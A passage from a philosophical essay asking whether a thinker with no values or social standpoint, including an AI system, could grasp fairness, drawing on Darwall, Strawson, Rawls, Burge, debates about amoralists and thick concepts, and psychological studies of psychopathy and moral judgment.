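A thinker that makes no demands never takes on this commitment. It could notice that everyone else has, as an atheist can see what a believer is committed to, but none of its own practices would require it to regard people as equals. This is a real difference, but it concerns why the thinker should *accept* that people have equal authority, not whether it can understand the idea.

The emphasis on demands also causes trouble for Darwall's own theory. He claims that addressing a demand to people gives them reasons they would not otherwise have, and that all moral obligation is second-personal in this way. *Rights and the second-person standpoint* argues that these two central claims lead to a dilemma. For example, a sleeping man has demanded nothing of you, but you are surely still obliged not to step on his foot.

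A natural answer is that the demand already existed. A review of *The Second-Person Standpoint* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes Darwall as saying that moral obligation involves demands that are "in force" from the perspective of the moral community. This answer protects the sleeping man by making actual speech unnecessary. But if people can be under an obligation without anybody addressing a demand to them, it is harder to see why a thinker must have addressed demands to understand obligations.

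Other philosophers treat claims as more basic than demands. *Moral Obligation* (2022) contrasts Darwall's account with the relational account that R. J. Wallace and Ariel Zylberman have each defended, on which an obligation is by nature connected to a claim that someone else has. The relational account seems to fit newborn babies better. A baby has a claim that its father not drop it, though it can't demand anything in Darwall's sense and doesn't know what a claim is.

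Darwall's theory may be more useful to the third answer as psychology. Isern-Mas and Gomila (2020), in *Naturalizing Darwall's Second Person Standpoint*, adapt it to explain how human morality works, including why moral norms motivate us. Children seem to learn much of what "unfair" means by quarrelling over toys and turns. But even if people usually acquire the concept this way, a different kind of thinker might be able to acquire it another way.

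### Strawson on resentment and desert

Strawson (1962), in *Freedom and Resentment*, argues that we care a great deal about other people's attitudes towards us, apart from any good or harm they do. In his example, if somebody treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt just as much as if he did it out of contempt, but I will resent it very much only in the second case. He calls resentment, gratitude and forgiveness "reactive attitudes" because they are responses to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show us.

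Excuses work in two ways. Some, such as "He was pushed" and "He didn't know", suggest that this particular injury showed no ill will, but we could still properly resent the man for other injuries. Others, such as "He's only a child" and "He's a hopeless schizophrenic", suggest that we should suspend resentment and similar attitudes towards him. We then tend to adopt what Strawson calls the "objective attitude", seeing the person as someone to manage, treat or train. If we see someone wholly in this way, we can't quarrel or reason with him, though we may still fight or negotiate with him.

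Strawson asked whether blame and punishment would make sense if earlier causes determined everything we do. His "optimists" defend both practices on the ground that they improve behaviour. His "pessimists" reply that this is the wrong sort of basis, since a man must really *deserve* his punishment. Strawson agrees that the optimists leave something out, and he finds it in the reactive attitudes. He thinks we cannot recover all that we mean by "desert" without them. A court that imprisons the burglar for four years only to frighten other burglars is managing him, whereas one that does so because he deserves it is responding to what he did to the people whose house he broke into.

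Darwall credits Strawson with the view that good consequences are a reason of the wrong kind for holding people responsible. Miller, in *"Freedom and Resentment" and Consequentialism*, denies that this was Strawson's point, and in Strawson's lecture the complaint about the wrong sort of basis comes from an imaginary pessimist. On either reading, desert is closely connected with resentment. Darwall also quotes Adam Smith's remark that resentment aims mainly to make the offender see that his victim "did not deserve to be treated in that manner". So desert concerns the victim as well as the offender.

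This is the third answer's strongest argument about the islander. The islander has lost food to gulls and storms, and it knows the pain of a crushed hand. But it has never met contempt, so it has never had to distinguish suffering a loss from being wronged. A thinker with no standpoint might adopt the objective attitude towards everybody, as a nurse might towards a delirious patient. It could work out which punishment would make the burglar less likely to steal again, but it would have no reason of its own to ask what he deserves.

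But a person can understand a concept without having any use for it. Strawson explains excuses clearly enough that someone could learn when and why people think resentment is justified. He also notes that we can take the objective attitude towards normal adults for a while, perhaps out of curiosity or to escape "the strains of involvement". A psychiatrist who takes this attitude all day at work does not lose the concept of desert, although it may help that she has relationships outside work in which people can annoy her.

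A judge can think a burglar deserves punishment without having been burgled herself. Strawson explains this through indignation, which is like resentment felt on behalf of somebody else. He thinks reactive attitudes count as "moral" because we can have them on behalf of others. But he doubts that indignation could exist by itself. Someone who had one of these kinds of attitude without any trace of the others would be "a moral idiot or a saint", far below or far above ordinary humanity.

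That is a reason to think that no human being could be a pure onlooker, who feels indignation for others but never resents anything on its own account, but it gives little reason to think that a pure onlooker would misunderstand desert. *The resentful and the indignant* questions Strawson's assumption that resentment and indignation must be appropriate under the same conditions. If the conditions differ, an onlooker might feel justified indignation even though nobody could ever wrong it. But a pure onlooker would still care what happens to people, so it would show that a thinker can do without claims of its own, not that it can do without values.

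### Street on where reasons come from

The philosopher Sharon Street is a constructivist about ethics. Constructivists hold that there are truths about what we ought to do, but that these truths depend on the "practical standpoint" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Constructivism in Metaethics*). In *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?* (2010), Street makes this standpoint the defining feature of constructivism. On her view, a claim about someone's reasons is true if it follows from what that person already values, together with the facts, and there would be no reasons in a world where nothing valued anything.

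Street's practical standpoint is the point of view of any creature that values something, so the islander has one. It has a reason to mend its roof because it values staying dry. But it has no standpoint in the other sense until it has somebody to deal with. Street's theory therefore doesn't support the claim that a thinker needs a place among others. At most, it supports the claim that a thinker needs values.

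Like Williams's theory, hers implies that a system without values has no reasons of its own but could still work out what Ana and Ben have reason to do. Similarly, a monk who has given up money can still understand what a loan is, even though money exists only because people accept it.

However, Street also treats judging something valuable as the same state of mind as valuing it. If so, a system that values nothing cannot judge that fairness is valuable, and can at most judge that people value it. This assumption is a form of internalism about value judgments, so anyone who rejects internalism will reject it. Even if it is true, the system can still say correctly what is fair from Ana's or Ben's point of view. It would have trouble only if fairness required a verdict that did not follow from what either of them values, and Street doesn't believe there are any such verdicts.

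### Relations that contain no "I"

"Ana has more than Ben" describes a relation without referring to the person thinking it, and someone with no connection to Ana or Ben could check it. The same is true of "Ana owes Ben 20", "Ben may not ask Ana for her reasons" and "The burglar deserves a shorter sentence".

Some relational concepts depend on the thinker's position. Suppose you are on the telephone to a stranger who has never learned which hand people call the left. You can explain that left is opposite to right, but he won't know which hand to raise unless you can both refer to something you have in common, such as the side of the body where most people's hearts are. Someone with no body or location might learn a lot of geometry and still be unable to use "left".

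"Unfair" does not depend on the speaker's position the way "left" and "right" do. A lamp can be on Ana's left and Ben's right, and both can describe it correctly. But if Ana calls the 40/40 split unfair and Ben calls it fair, they disagree, and changing seats would not settle it. A bystander who joins in will contradict one of them. Whether the split is fair depends on what Ana and Ben did and need, not on the speaker's place among them. So even if fairness is a relation, it does not follow that one must stand in that relation to grasp it, just as people without children can grasp what a parent is.

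The third answer can be weakened to meet this objection. Understanding fairness may require only that one has at some time been a party to some division, not necessarily the one being judged. A man with no children still had parents, and a bystander at Ana and Ben's table has waited in queues and paid bills. Everyone we know to have understood fairness has had a place among others, so no ordinary example can refute the weaker claim.

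The same lack of examples also makes this view hard to support. Suppose the islander finds a crate of law reports and can read them. It learns that one man took another's winter stores, that he knew whose they were, and that he laughed. The islander already knows what losing winter stores means. It has to learn that taking them can also express what the taker thinks of the owner, and that people may demand an apology as well as their food back. It might be able to learn this by reading many cases. Smith thought that a person who grew up alone could no more judge his own conduct than the beauty of his own face, because only society provides the mirror. But a good description can replace a mirror for some purposes, and the law reports would describe the conduct of many people.

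Part of the islander's standpoint also exists already. A sailor who landed tomorrow and took its fish would wrong the islander, even though no one had done so before. Darwall's theory requires a capacity to make and answer demands, which he calls "second-personal competence", and the islander may well have this capacity before it meets anyone.

It is hard to see how anyone could wrong a system without values, since nothing matters to it. Yet it might still owe things to others. The executor of a will must give the heirs what is theirs, and she can know exactly what she owes them without having any claim on the estate. A system that could recognise people's demands, comply with them and answer for its mistakes would be in something like her position. Whether it could really answer for anything without caring is a hard question, but if it could, a system could have a standpoint without having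 values.

### The impartial spectator and the original position

Fairness often requires people to set their own position aside. If a judge's brother is charged with burglary, she must hand the case to another judge. Adam Smith suggested that we assess our conduct by imagining how an "impartial spectator" would view it, someone well informed who has no stake in the matter. A thinker with no place among others has no stake in any matter, so it might seem ideally suited to judging what is fair.

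Smith's spectator, though, gives up only his partiality and keeps his feelings. He imagines himself in each person's position and approves of Ben's resentment only if he can go along with it. Darwall adds that impartial blame comes from a shared perspective. Someone who feels guilty sees that blame is appropriate from a point of view he and his victim share as members of the moral community, not just from the victim's own. On this account, the other judge is impartial between the burglar and the householder because she belongs to the same community as both.

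Being impartial also differs from having nothing to be partial to. A judge who resists the wish to protect her brother deserves credit that a tossed coin does not. But this concerns her character, not whether the verdict is fair or whether a thinker without brothers could understand why it is fair.

The most famous device for setting one's position aside comes from Rawls, whose work is the main source of contemporary constructivism, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asks which principles people would choose for their society in an "original position", behind a "veil of ignorance". They know general facts about human life but not their own class, talents, health or aims. Each tries only to do well for herself. Because nobody knows who she will be, nobody can tilt the rules in her own favour.

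Rawls meant this for the basic institutions of a society, but Ana and Ben's case shows how the reasoning works on a small scale. A chooser has to pick a split without knowing whether she will be Ana, who worked six hours, or Ben, who worked two and has medical costs of 20. Suppose she is cautious and wants the worse position to be as good as possible. If she cares about money left after costs, she picks 30/50, because the worse position has 30 under that split, compared with 20 under 40/40 and nothing under 60/20. If she cares about pay per hour, she picks 60/20, because the worse position gets 10, compared with about 6.67 under 40/40 and 5 under 30/50.

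If she is not cautious and only wants to maximize her expected money after costs, all three splits are equally good to her, because she has an even chance of being either person and the average is always 30.

The choice of principles therefore depends on what the chooser wants. Rawls has to give his choosers interests, so he supposes that they want primary goods such as income and opportunities, whatever else they turn out to want. A chooser who cared about nothing would have no reason to prefer one principle to another. She would sign a constitution that enslaved half the population, because she would not mind being in that half. This looks like a good argument that fairness needs values, since even a device designed to remove bias doesn't work without them.

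But although the choosers must have interests, the person who works out what they would choose need not. The calculations above required only the sums, the six and two hours, and a statement of what the chooser wants, so someone could do them without wishing to be Ana or Ben. An economist can predict what nervous investors will buy without being nervous or owning any shares. Similarly, a system without values could model the choosers in the original position without being one of them.

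Deciding what the veil should hide comes before the modelling and is harder. In the small version, the veil hides who worked longer hours, and Ana might object that this is exactly what should count. Rawls defended the design of the original position partly by checking whether its results fit our considered judgements about justice. Darwall thinks that theories of this kind rest on the equal authority of persons to make claims on one another, and he quotes Rawls's description of persons as "self-originating" sources of valid claims. If Darwall is right, the veil represents something that people already have a right to demand, and a thinker that only runs the calculations has not yet understood why they concern fairness.

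This objection is better than the one about interests, but it too requires only that the thinker understand that people can make claims, not that it have claims of its own. A system that could explain why Ana objects to hiding the hours and why Ben wants to hide them would understand a good deal about what the veil is for, even though it could not complain that the veil had been unfair to it.

### Taking part in equality

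In *The Uncertain Future Of Human Equality*, the political theorist Joshua Foa Dienstag denies that human equality is a biological fact, because no single characteristic belongs to all human beings and to nothing else. Following Aristotle and Jean-Jacques Rousseau, he locates equality in relationships such as friendship and citizenship, which people can enter only with one another's cooperation. He argues that a machine that throws balls into the air is not playing catch with you. Similarly, artificial intelligences cannot take part in the give-and-take of political decisions, he argues, because they have "no values of their own" and therefore care about nothing.

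This view is persuasive as a claim about taking part. When citizens argue about a tax, each can compromise by giving up something they care about. A participant that cared about nothing could propose compromises but could not make one, since it would have nothing to concede. Anderson's ideal of people who relate as equals also seems to require that each can object to how the others treat her, and a thinker to which nothing matters would have no reason to object.

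But one can be a party to equality without grasping the concept. Dienstag himself points out that we give rights to people with profound brain injuries and to people who could never learn the rules of chess. A baby is the moral equal of its doctor and does not know it. The view therefore needs a further argument to show that grasping the concept requires being a party to equality.

Dienstag's remarks about conversation suggest an argument that machines can't understand equality. He says that people who really take part in a relationship engage one another "with the same sorts of motives and meanings", and that a computer that speaks to you is so far only simulating a conversation. If a machine's words have no meaning because it isn't a real participant in language, it can't mean anything by "equal". But this argument, like Haugeland's complaint, would apply just as much to "triangle", so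 it gives us no special reason to doubt that the machine understands equality.

It is more plausible that someone outside these relationships lacks a particular kind of appreciation. A critic who has never played the violin can explain better than most violinists why a performance failed, but she knows only from their reports what it is like to play a difficult passage. Similarly, a thinker that nobody could treat unfairly might explain Ben's complaint better than Ben can, without ever having had a complaint of its own. The thinker falls short of the highest grade of grasp if that means knowing what it is like to be treated unfairly. But if it means seeing why unfairness gives Ana a reason to change the split, the relevant facts are about Ana and Ben, and nothing in Darwall's or Strawson's account prevents a third party from seeing them.

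## The view that no values are needed

Someone whom nobody could ever cheat might still see why the 40/40 split cheats Ana. The fourth answer is that a thinker could also see this without caring about Ana or anything else. On this view, judging that a split is unfair requires only a grasp of the concept, while minding the unfairness requires something more, which a thinker can lack.

Most of the arguments for this view come from philosophers' discussions of people who lack moral concern or who only partly understand the words they use. These people still want things, so the arguments need some adapting before they apply to a system to which nothing matters.

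### The amoralist

Moral philosophers have long tried to answer the amoralist, who agrees that an act is wrong but asks why he should care. In *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989), David Brink pointed out that if the plain form of internalism is true, such a person is conceptually impossible, because anyone who is completely unmoved has not really judged the act wrong. But we can apparently imagine an amoralist without contradiction, and he seems to mean by "wrong" what everyone else means. Brink concluded that motivation is not part of moral concepts.

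The philosopher Sigrún Svavarsdóttir gave a more detailed example in 1999. Virginia asks Patrick to help a politically persecuted stranger, which would require almost no sacrifice from him. He agrees that he has a moral obligation to help, but he can't be bothered, and he shows no regret afterwards.

Hare had already suggested how an internalist could explain what such people say. In *The Language of Morals*, he noted that we sometimes use a moral word in "inverted commas", to report what other people call wrong or obligatory without endorsing it. A teenager might say that he "ought" to write to his aunt, meaning only that his parents think he should. Perhaps Patrick likewise means only that most people would say he has an obligation to help the stranger.

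But Patrick might disagree with most people. Suppose everyone in his town thinks it is all right to turn persecuted strangers away. Patrick thinks the town is wrong, and that he is too, but he still does nothing. He can't be reporting the town's opinion, because he rejects it. An internalist could say that he is reporting the opinion of Virginia, or of some wiser town. This is less convincing if Patrick reaches his verdict before hearing anyone else's.

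The same test applies to a system without values. If it used "unfair" to mean only "what the villagers call unfair", it could have no view about the film company's money until the villagers had finished arguing, and could only predict what they would say.

Svavarsdóttir treats Patrick's behaviour as something to explain, as Wallace (2001) sets out in a commentary on her article. Her argument doesn't rely on our finding him conceivable. Externalists can say that Patrick makes a moral judgment and doesn't care. Internalists can say that he has some motivation too faint to show, or that he isn't making a moral judgment. But internalists also have to exclude the externalist explanation from the start, and anyone who excludes an explanation with no obvious fault has to give a reason. They can't just say that moral judgments motivate by definition, since that is the point in dispute.

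Robert Johnson, another commentator, doubts that we treat people like Patrick as having accepted a moral judgment. He thinks Virginia would go back over the injustice in detail, as if she still had to convince Patrick. In her reply, Svavarsdóttir (2001) guesses that many of us would give up on him. Those who carried on might be hoping that the details would move him, or might find it hard to believe that anyone would bother to make moral judgments without some commitment to morality. She thinks externalists can therefore explain Virginia's behaviour too.

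Svavarsdóttir's argument puts the burden of proof on the internalist, but it doesn't show that Patrick understands what he is saying. An internalist with an independently convincing account of moral concepts could still use that account to conclude that Patrick doesn't understand.

### Colour words without colour

Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* has an earlier version of Rodogno's blind woman with a colour detector. Smith's character has been blind from birth but calls tomatoes red and grass green as reliably as anybody. Some philosophers would say that she has mastered colour concepts, and others that mastery requires being able to have the visual experiences. Both sides accept that she is reliable, so her reliability can't settle whether she has mastered the concepts.

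Smith thinks the same is true of the amoralist. Patrick's fluency with "obligation" doesn't show that he has the concept when the question is whether fluency is enough. Smith concludes that amoralists try to make moral judgments and fail. This avoids the problem with the inverted-commas account, because it doesn't require Patrick to be talking about anyone's opinions.

Given the comparison with the blind woman, externalists can't treat fluency as proof that someone grasps a concept, but the comparison doesn't show that Patrick fails to grasp one. If the blind woman says a traffic light is green and a sighted driver says it is red, one of them is mistaken, so they appear to be talking about the same thing. She lacks something the driver has, but she can apparently still think about red.

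It is also easier to say what she lacks than what Patrick lacks. She has never seen red, and it is at least plausible that "red" is partly about how things look. But Patrick could tell Virginia how grave the injustice is, who is to blame and what would put it right. If he lacks only a wish to help, he hasn't failed to notice a feature of the injustice.

An internalist might reply that Patrick has failed to notice the importance of his obligation. Wallace's commentary distinguishes two versions of Patrick. One thinks his obligation counts strongly in favour of helping, but is too depressed to be moved by it. The other, a cynic, accepts that he has the obligation but denies that it gives him any reason to act. Wallace thinks both are possible, and that the cynic makes no simple conceptual mistake. Moral considerations only "aspire" to be reasons, meaning that people offer them to one another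 as reasons and bring up their children to treat them as reasons. Someone who rejected them without realising that almost everyone else accepts them would be missing something, if only about how people live.

A system without values could know that people treat unfairness as a reason, what they do about it, and how surprised they would be to learn that it wasn't one.

But Wallace's and Svavarsdóttir's views both limit what such a system could grasp. Wallace holds that people who judge that they have a reason to do something are motivated to do it insofar as they are rational. Svavarsdóttir suggests, tentatively, that accepting that a moral judgment gives one a reason mainly means being ready to consider it when deciding what to do, and that this readiness shows a commitment to morality. If she is right, a system that cared about nothing could judge that 40/40 was unfair to Ana, but not that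 the unfairness gave it a reason to act. So the amoralist argument supports the view that such a system could reach the middle grade of grasp, but not Dishaw's version of the highest grade.

In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) still believes that moral judgment and motivation are necessarily connected in some way. But he no longer thinks that philosophers who analyse moral concepts differently from him must be wrong about the concepts they themselves use, because ordinary moral thinking may be more diverse than he had assumed. Although he isn't discussing amoralists, this concession makes it harder to insist that Patrick must be failing to use *the* concept of obligation.

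Smith now holds that moral concepts, as he analyses them, are available to anyone who can grasp the basic structure of the world. This claim gives less support than it appears to for the view that no values are needed, because his argument starts with a thinker who wants to find out whether reflection alone can give it any knowledge. The thinker reflects, discovers that it exists, and so satisfies its desire. It then realises that it is an agent, something that learns about the world and satisfies its desires there. A system that wanted nothing could follow this argument about another thinker, but the argument would not be true of the system itself.

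### Is the criticism part of the word?

Patrick talks about obligation, a thin concept. Thick words might seem to be a bigger problem for the fourth answer, because calling an act cruel or a show lewd seems to criticise it. Väyrynen doubts that the criticism is part of what such words mean, and he bases much of his case on people who object to the words themselves.

Suppose Clara thinks there is nothing bad about displays of sexuality, and regards "lewd" as a prude's word. If it meant "sexually explicit and bad for that reason", she should be happy to say, "The show isn't lewd," because she thinks nothing is bad for that reason. But she would probably avoid saying this, just as she would avoid asking, "Is the show lewd?" or saying, "If the show is lewd, the newspapers will complain." Speakers who use a word in a denial, a question or an "if" clause usually aren't committed to what it means.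 For example, asking whether Ben is a bachelor doesn't commit anyone to his being unmarried. Since Clara still feels that using "lewd" in these sentences would be going along with the prudes, the criticism seems to be conveyed by something other than the word's meaning.

People can also use a word like "lewd" without the criticism it usually expresses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an example from the philosopher Matti Eklund, in which someone says that a carnival was fun but not lewd, and that she hopes it will be lewd next year. She seems to be speaking literally, and she obviously isn't hoping for something she considers bad.

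Väyrynen's explanation is that most people who use "lewd" disapprove of what they apply it to, and everybody knows this. So a speaker who uses the word without saying otherwise seems to disapprove too, even though her main point is only to describe the show. Disapproval usually accompanies the word, but it isn't part of what makes the description true.

If "unfair" works in the same way, Ana describes the 40/40 split when she calls it unfair, and Ben infers that she objects to it, since people who use the word nearly always object. A system without values could then make the same true statement as Ana, but Ben would wrongly infer that the system objected to the split, unless he knew what he was talking to.

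Eklund (2014), in *Thickness and Evaluation*, raises an objection about "good" in general that is like Kirchin's about "morally good". He imagines a woman who has been reading Nietzsche and decides that the practice of calling things good and bad rests on a defective ideology. She won't say that giving to charity is good or that it isn't, or ask whether it is. Eklund finds it more natural to say that "good" evaluates things as part of its meaning, and that people who use it without qualms also convey that they approve of evaluating things in that way. If "good" can carry both kinds of evaluation, "lewd" can too.

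This is a strong objection, and it would also apply to "unfair". Someone might regard all talk of fairness as the grumbling of the weak, and avoid the word for the same reason. Her avoidance would show that she rejects judging things by their fairness, but not whether criticism is part of the word's meaning.

The encyclopedia also reports experimental evidence from Pascale Willemsen and Kevin Reuter that people find it easier to set aside the praise in positive words than the criticism in negative ones. So people might accept "The split was fair, but I don't mean that as praise" more readily than "The split was unfair, but I don't mean that as criticism." Willemsen and Reuter suggest that this reflects social norms about praising and criticising. If so, the evidence leaves open whether "fair" and "unfair" differ in meaning.

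Elstein and Hurka's analysis gives another argument that evaluation is part of what these words mean. Since "just" leaves open which features of a distribution count, Elstein and Hurka need the word "good" to say what people with rival theories of justice disagree about.

Väyrynen, in *Thick Concepts and Underdetermination*, answers that plainly descriptive words leave just as much open. Suppose that a patient has six hours of mild pain on Monday and one hour of severe pain on Tuesday. Which day was more painful? The meaning of "painful" doesn't settle how to weigh duration against intensity, so we rely on context. We don't conclude that "painful" is a word of praise or blame. Similarly, the meaning of "fair" may leave open how to weigh Ana's hours against Ben's medical costs. Väyrynen allows that people often fill such gaps with their values, but he denies that using the words requires this.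 Psychologists who study selfishness, for instance, can choose a working standard for what counts as selfish without asking which acts are wrong.

Väyrynen is right that a gap in a word's meaning does not show that evaluation fills it. But psychologists can choose a standard of selfishness because they only need one that suits their experiment, much as the programmers of the tax program chose a limit. Ana wants to know whether 40/40 is fair to her, so if someone stipulated that an hour of work counts the same as ten units of medical costs, she would ask why.

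Väyrynen's view is also limited to the overall verdict that something is good or bad for being lewd, selfish or unfair. According to the encyclopedia, it allows the description itself to include evaluation, as when we say that a courageous person accepts risks for the sake of worthwhile goals. On Broome's account of fairness, the description of an unfair act includes what people owe one another. So even if Väyrynen is right, a system that used "unfair" without disapproving of anything would still have to understand "owe".

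### Arthritis in the thigh

Perhaps it could leave some of that understanding to other people. In "Individualism and the Mental" (1979), the philosopher Tyler Burge described a man who has had arthritis for years. He knows that he has it in his wrists and fingers, that it is painful, and that it is more common in older people. One day he tells his doctor that the arthritis has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man accepts the correction and asks what is wrong with his thigh.

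Burge argued that the man had the concept of arthritis all along. Before the correction, he had a false belief about arthritis, not a true belief about a broader ailment of his own invention. Burge then imagined the same man, with the same body and experiences, in a community that also uses the word "arthritis" for pains in the thigh. His belief there would be true, and about a different condition. So what the man thinks depends partly on how the people around him use the word.

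If this is right, a thinker can have a concept it only partly understands, as long as it belongs to a community that uses the concept properly. A system without values might then have the concept of unfairness even if it missed something that only people who care can understand.

Burge admitted that this has limits. If someone seemed to think an orangutan was a fruit drink, we would doubt that he had the concept of an orangutan at all. Missing the point of "unfair" might be as serious a mistake. But a later example of Burge's suggests otherwise. A man who can recognise sofas comes to suspect that they are works of art and were never meant for sitting on. He is wrong about what sofas are for, but his odd theory is still about sofas. A system without values need not be as mistaken as he is, since it could know that people use "unfair" to complain about how others treat them.

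Deference might also explain how an outsider can use words like "lewd". According to Eklund, perhaps only people who share a certain outlook can pick out lewdness for themselves. Everyone else could still refer to it through them, just as someone who overhears a stranger's name can ask who he is. A language might therefore have the word only if some of its speakers share the outlook, but not all of them have to.

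Deference lets a thinker have thoughts about unfairness, including false ones. This is less than the lowest grade of grasp, because Burge's patient defers and still sorts one of his own cases wrongly. Deference also doesn't help anyone explain a verdict. Eleanor, who took her friend's word that eating meat is wrong, may be unable to say why it is.

Medicine also has recognised experts, but it is far from clear who the experts on fairness are. While the villagers were arguing about the film company's money, a system that relied on their judgement would have had no agreed view to follow.

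Accepting correction may itself require values, since Burge's patient accepts his doctor's correction because he wants to know what is wrong with his leg. But a system could be built to revise its use of "unfair" whenever competent users corrected it. It is hard to say what caring about the correction would add, as it is with the uncaring geometer who repairs its faulty proofs.

### A community that cares

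Some internalists accept that Patrick is possible but still think that moral judgment is necessarily tied to motivation, and they look for that tie in his community.

The philosopher Jon Tresan prepared the way for this view by distinguishing two claims that people often confuse. One is that a belief counts as *moral* only if motivation accompanies it, and the other is that the motivation is part of the belief. The first could be true even if the second is false. Similarly, a woman counts as a grandmother only if she has a grandchild, but the grandchild isn't part of her, and she would have been the same woman without one. If motivation only has to accompany the belief, it doesn't have to be in the same person. It might be enough that people in the community are generally moved by such beliefs.

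Matt Bedke supports this idea by changing the example to an island where everyone is like Patrick and always has been. The islanders sort acts with two words that a visitor translates as "fair" and "unfair". But no islander has ever hesitated to do what they call "unfair", complained about it, or taught a child to avoid it. They use the words much as we use the names of cloud formations. Hare's missionary would have no reason to write "unfair" beside the second word in his phrase book, even if the islanders applied it to exactly the acts that we call unfair.

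It is much easier to accept that Patrick makes moral judgments if he lives among people who care about fairness than if he lives on an island where everyone is like him. Bedke explains this by proposing that one purpose of moral judgments is to motivate people. A judgment can have this purpose and fail to achieve it, just as a failing heart is still an organ for pumping blood. Patrick's judgments fail in this way, but nothing suggests that the islanders' judgments ever had this purpose.

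The tie to the community can't be too strict. Suppose an illness leaves every villager apathetic for a winter, so that they take whatever fish they like and feel nothing about it. They surely don't lose the concept of unfairness that winter and regain it when they recover. So the community's past concern must be enough to sustain the concept for a while, though it is unclear for how long. If the apathy lasted for ten generations, "unfair" might slowly become a purely descriptive word, like the name of a type of cloud, with no definite point at which it changed.

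Patrick grew up in his community, but it is also unclear whether a system without values could belong to one. If belonging means learning the word from people who care about fairness and answering to them for using it correctly, a system could qualify. If it means having judgments whose purpose is to motivate, the answer depends largely on whom they are supposed to motivate. The villagers might build a system to advise them on dividing the catch. Its verdicts would be meant to motivate the villagers, and might do so very reliably, without motivating the system itself. Bedke's theory is about judges who are supposed to be motivated by their own judgments, so it would have to be extended somewhat to cover such an adviser.

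### No values here, or no values anywhere

All four arguments share a weakness because they rely on people who do have values. These people are Virginia in Patrick's case, the prudes in Clara's, and the doctor in the case of Burge's patient. An opponent could object that the thinkers in these arguments still depend on other people's values, so the arguments don't show that a thinker can do without values.

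The objection conflates the claim that a particular thinker could grasp fairness without having any values with the claim that somebody could grasp it in a world where nothing had ever mattered to anyone. The arguments about deference and community support only the first claim. The argument about community even counts against the second, because an island of people like Patrick would have no concept of fairness for anyone to grasp.

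The amoralist argument doesn't establish either claim by itself. Patrick doesn't care about strangers, but he presumably cares about other things, such as his own comfort. Suppose he stops caring about money, then about his reputation, his comfort and finally his life. It doesn't seem that he must forget what "unfair" means at any point. But he learned the word while things still mattered to him, perhaps by quarrelling over toys. So this shows at most that a thinker could *keep* the concept after losing their values, not that they could acquire it without ever having had any.

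Only Väyrynen's view offers any support for the claim about a world without values. A sexually explicit show would be just as explicit if nobody minded or enjoyed it, so if "lewd" is only a description, thinkers to whom nothing mattered could in principle have a word for the same thing. They could also have words for equal and proportionate shares. But "unfair" involves what people owe one another. In a world where nobody could want a share or mind going without one, it is hard to see what anyone would owe, or why a thinker would come up with the idea.

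For most purposes, the claim about a particular thinker is the one that matters, because any system we could ask about fairness would exist in a world with people who care about it. The system's dependence on those people isn't a defect in itself. A doctor who has never been in pain can study it only because her patients feel it, but she may understand it well. Fairness concerns beings to whom things matter, so anyone who studies it depends on such beings in the same way.

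Dependence becomes a defect if the system has to consult people for every new verdict. A system that could only repeat what the villagers had decided would have borrowed their concept, as Burge's patient borrows his doctor's. But if it could reach a verdict on the film company's money while the villagers were still arguing, and defend it with reasons they recognised as good, the understanding would be its own, even though others had taught it.

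None of this shows that such a system is possible, and philosophers invented Patrick to suit their arguments. But some real people seem to have very little moral concern, and psychologists have tested what they understand.

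## What people with impaired moral concern understand

If caring is part of the concept of unfairness, people who care very little about others should have a damaged concept, and the damage should show in how they sort and explain cases as well as in whether they cheat. They might instead behave terribly and still judge as well as anyone if caring is separate from the concept. Studying real people who resemble Patrick could help settle this, but only if they really lack concern and psychologists can find out what they understand.

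Most of the evidence comes from people with psychopathy, a set of traits that includes callousness, manipulativeness, impulsiveness and a lack of guilt. Clinicians usually measure it with the Hare Psychopathy Checklist, which has twenty items scored from 0 to 2. The usual threshold is 30 out of 40, though European researchers often use 26. The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, whose work the checklist draws on, thought that people with psychopathy had a kind of moral colour-blindness. According to Sackris, in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, this idea is present throughout the history of the diagnosis. Cleckley wrote that one patient could repeat the words but had no way to realise that he didn't understand them. This patient resembles Smith's imaginary blind woman, who uses colour words.

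In 1997 the psychologist Robert Blair and his colleagues measured how psychopathic men's skin responded to pictures. Pictures of crying faces affected these men less than they affected other men, but pictures of a snake, a shark's mouth and an angry face affected both groups equally. The psychopathic men seemed less responsive to other people's distress but not to threats against themselves.

### Rules that a teacher can cancel

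Most people think pupils may call out in class if the teacher cancels the rule about raising hands, but that hitting is wrong even if the teacher allows it. Psychologists use questions like these to separate moral rules from conventional ones. They also ask how serious each offence is and why it is wrong, and people tend to mention harm to a victim only when the offence is moral. Children as young as three draw the distinction reliably.

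The test looks well suited to detecting a damaged concept, because someone could know every school rule and still not see that hitting is a different kind of offence from calling out in class.

In a study published in 1995, Blair gave a version of the test to ten psychopathic men in a secure treatment facility. Six of them failed to draw the distinction as other people do. Blair had expected such men to treat moral rules as conventions, but these six instead said that no authority could permit even the conventional offences. He suggested that they wanted to seem reformed so that they would be released sooner. Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, mentions another possibility, that these men regard every rule as a moral one. We can't choose between these explanations from the answers of six men who had a reason to lie, especially as the checklist counts pathological lying as a sign of psychopathy.

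In 2012 Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl tried to remove the reason to lie. They gave people a list of offences and told them that half were wrong whatever the rules said, so people could no longer look good by calling everything wrong. Overall psychopathy scores now made no difference to how accurately people sorted the offences, while intelligence explained 54 per cent of the variation in their answers.

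Levy objects that this changed the task. Blair had asked the men what they themselves thought was wrong, but the new instructions in effect asked them to predict what most people would think. An anthropologist can make such predictions about a community whose morality she rejects. Knowing that exactly half the offences belonged in each group also made the sorting easier.

Levy is right that the new task doesn't show what the participants believed, but the lowest grade of grasp requires only correct sorting, and people with very little concern for others apparently managed that. However, those who scored high on the emotional part of the checklist sorted somewhat less accurately. Levy's explanation is that they had to use their own judgment, which was worse, when they couldn't work out what other people would say.

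A study of young people by Mairead Dolan and Rachael Fullam (2010) provides similar evidence. Participants high in psychopathy could tell moral offences from conventional ones, but they could not reliably apply the idea that moral offences are wrong even if an authority permits them. Sackris says that attempts to replicate Blair's result have failed "without exception" and counts this study among the failures. Levy calls it partial support, which seems fairer because the participants had some trouble with the idea Blair was testing.

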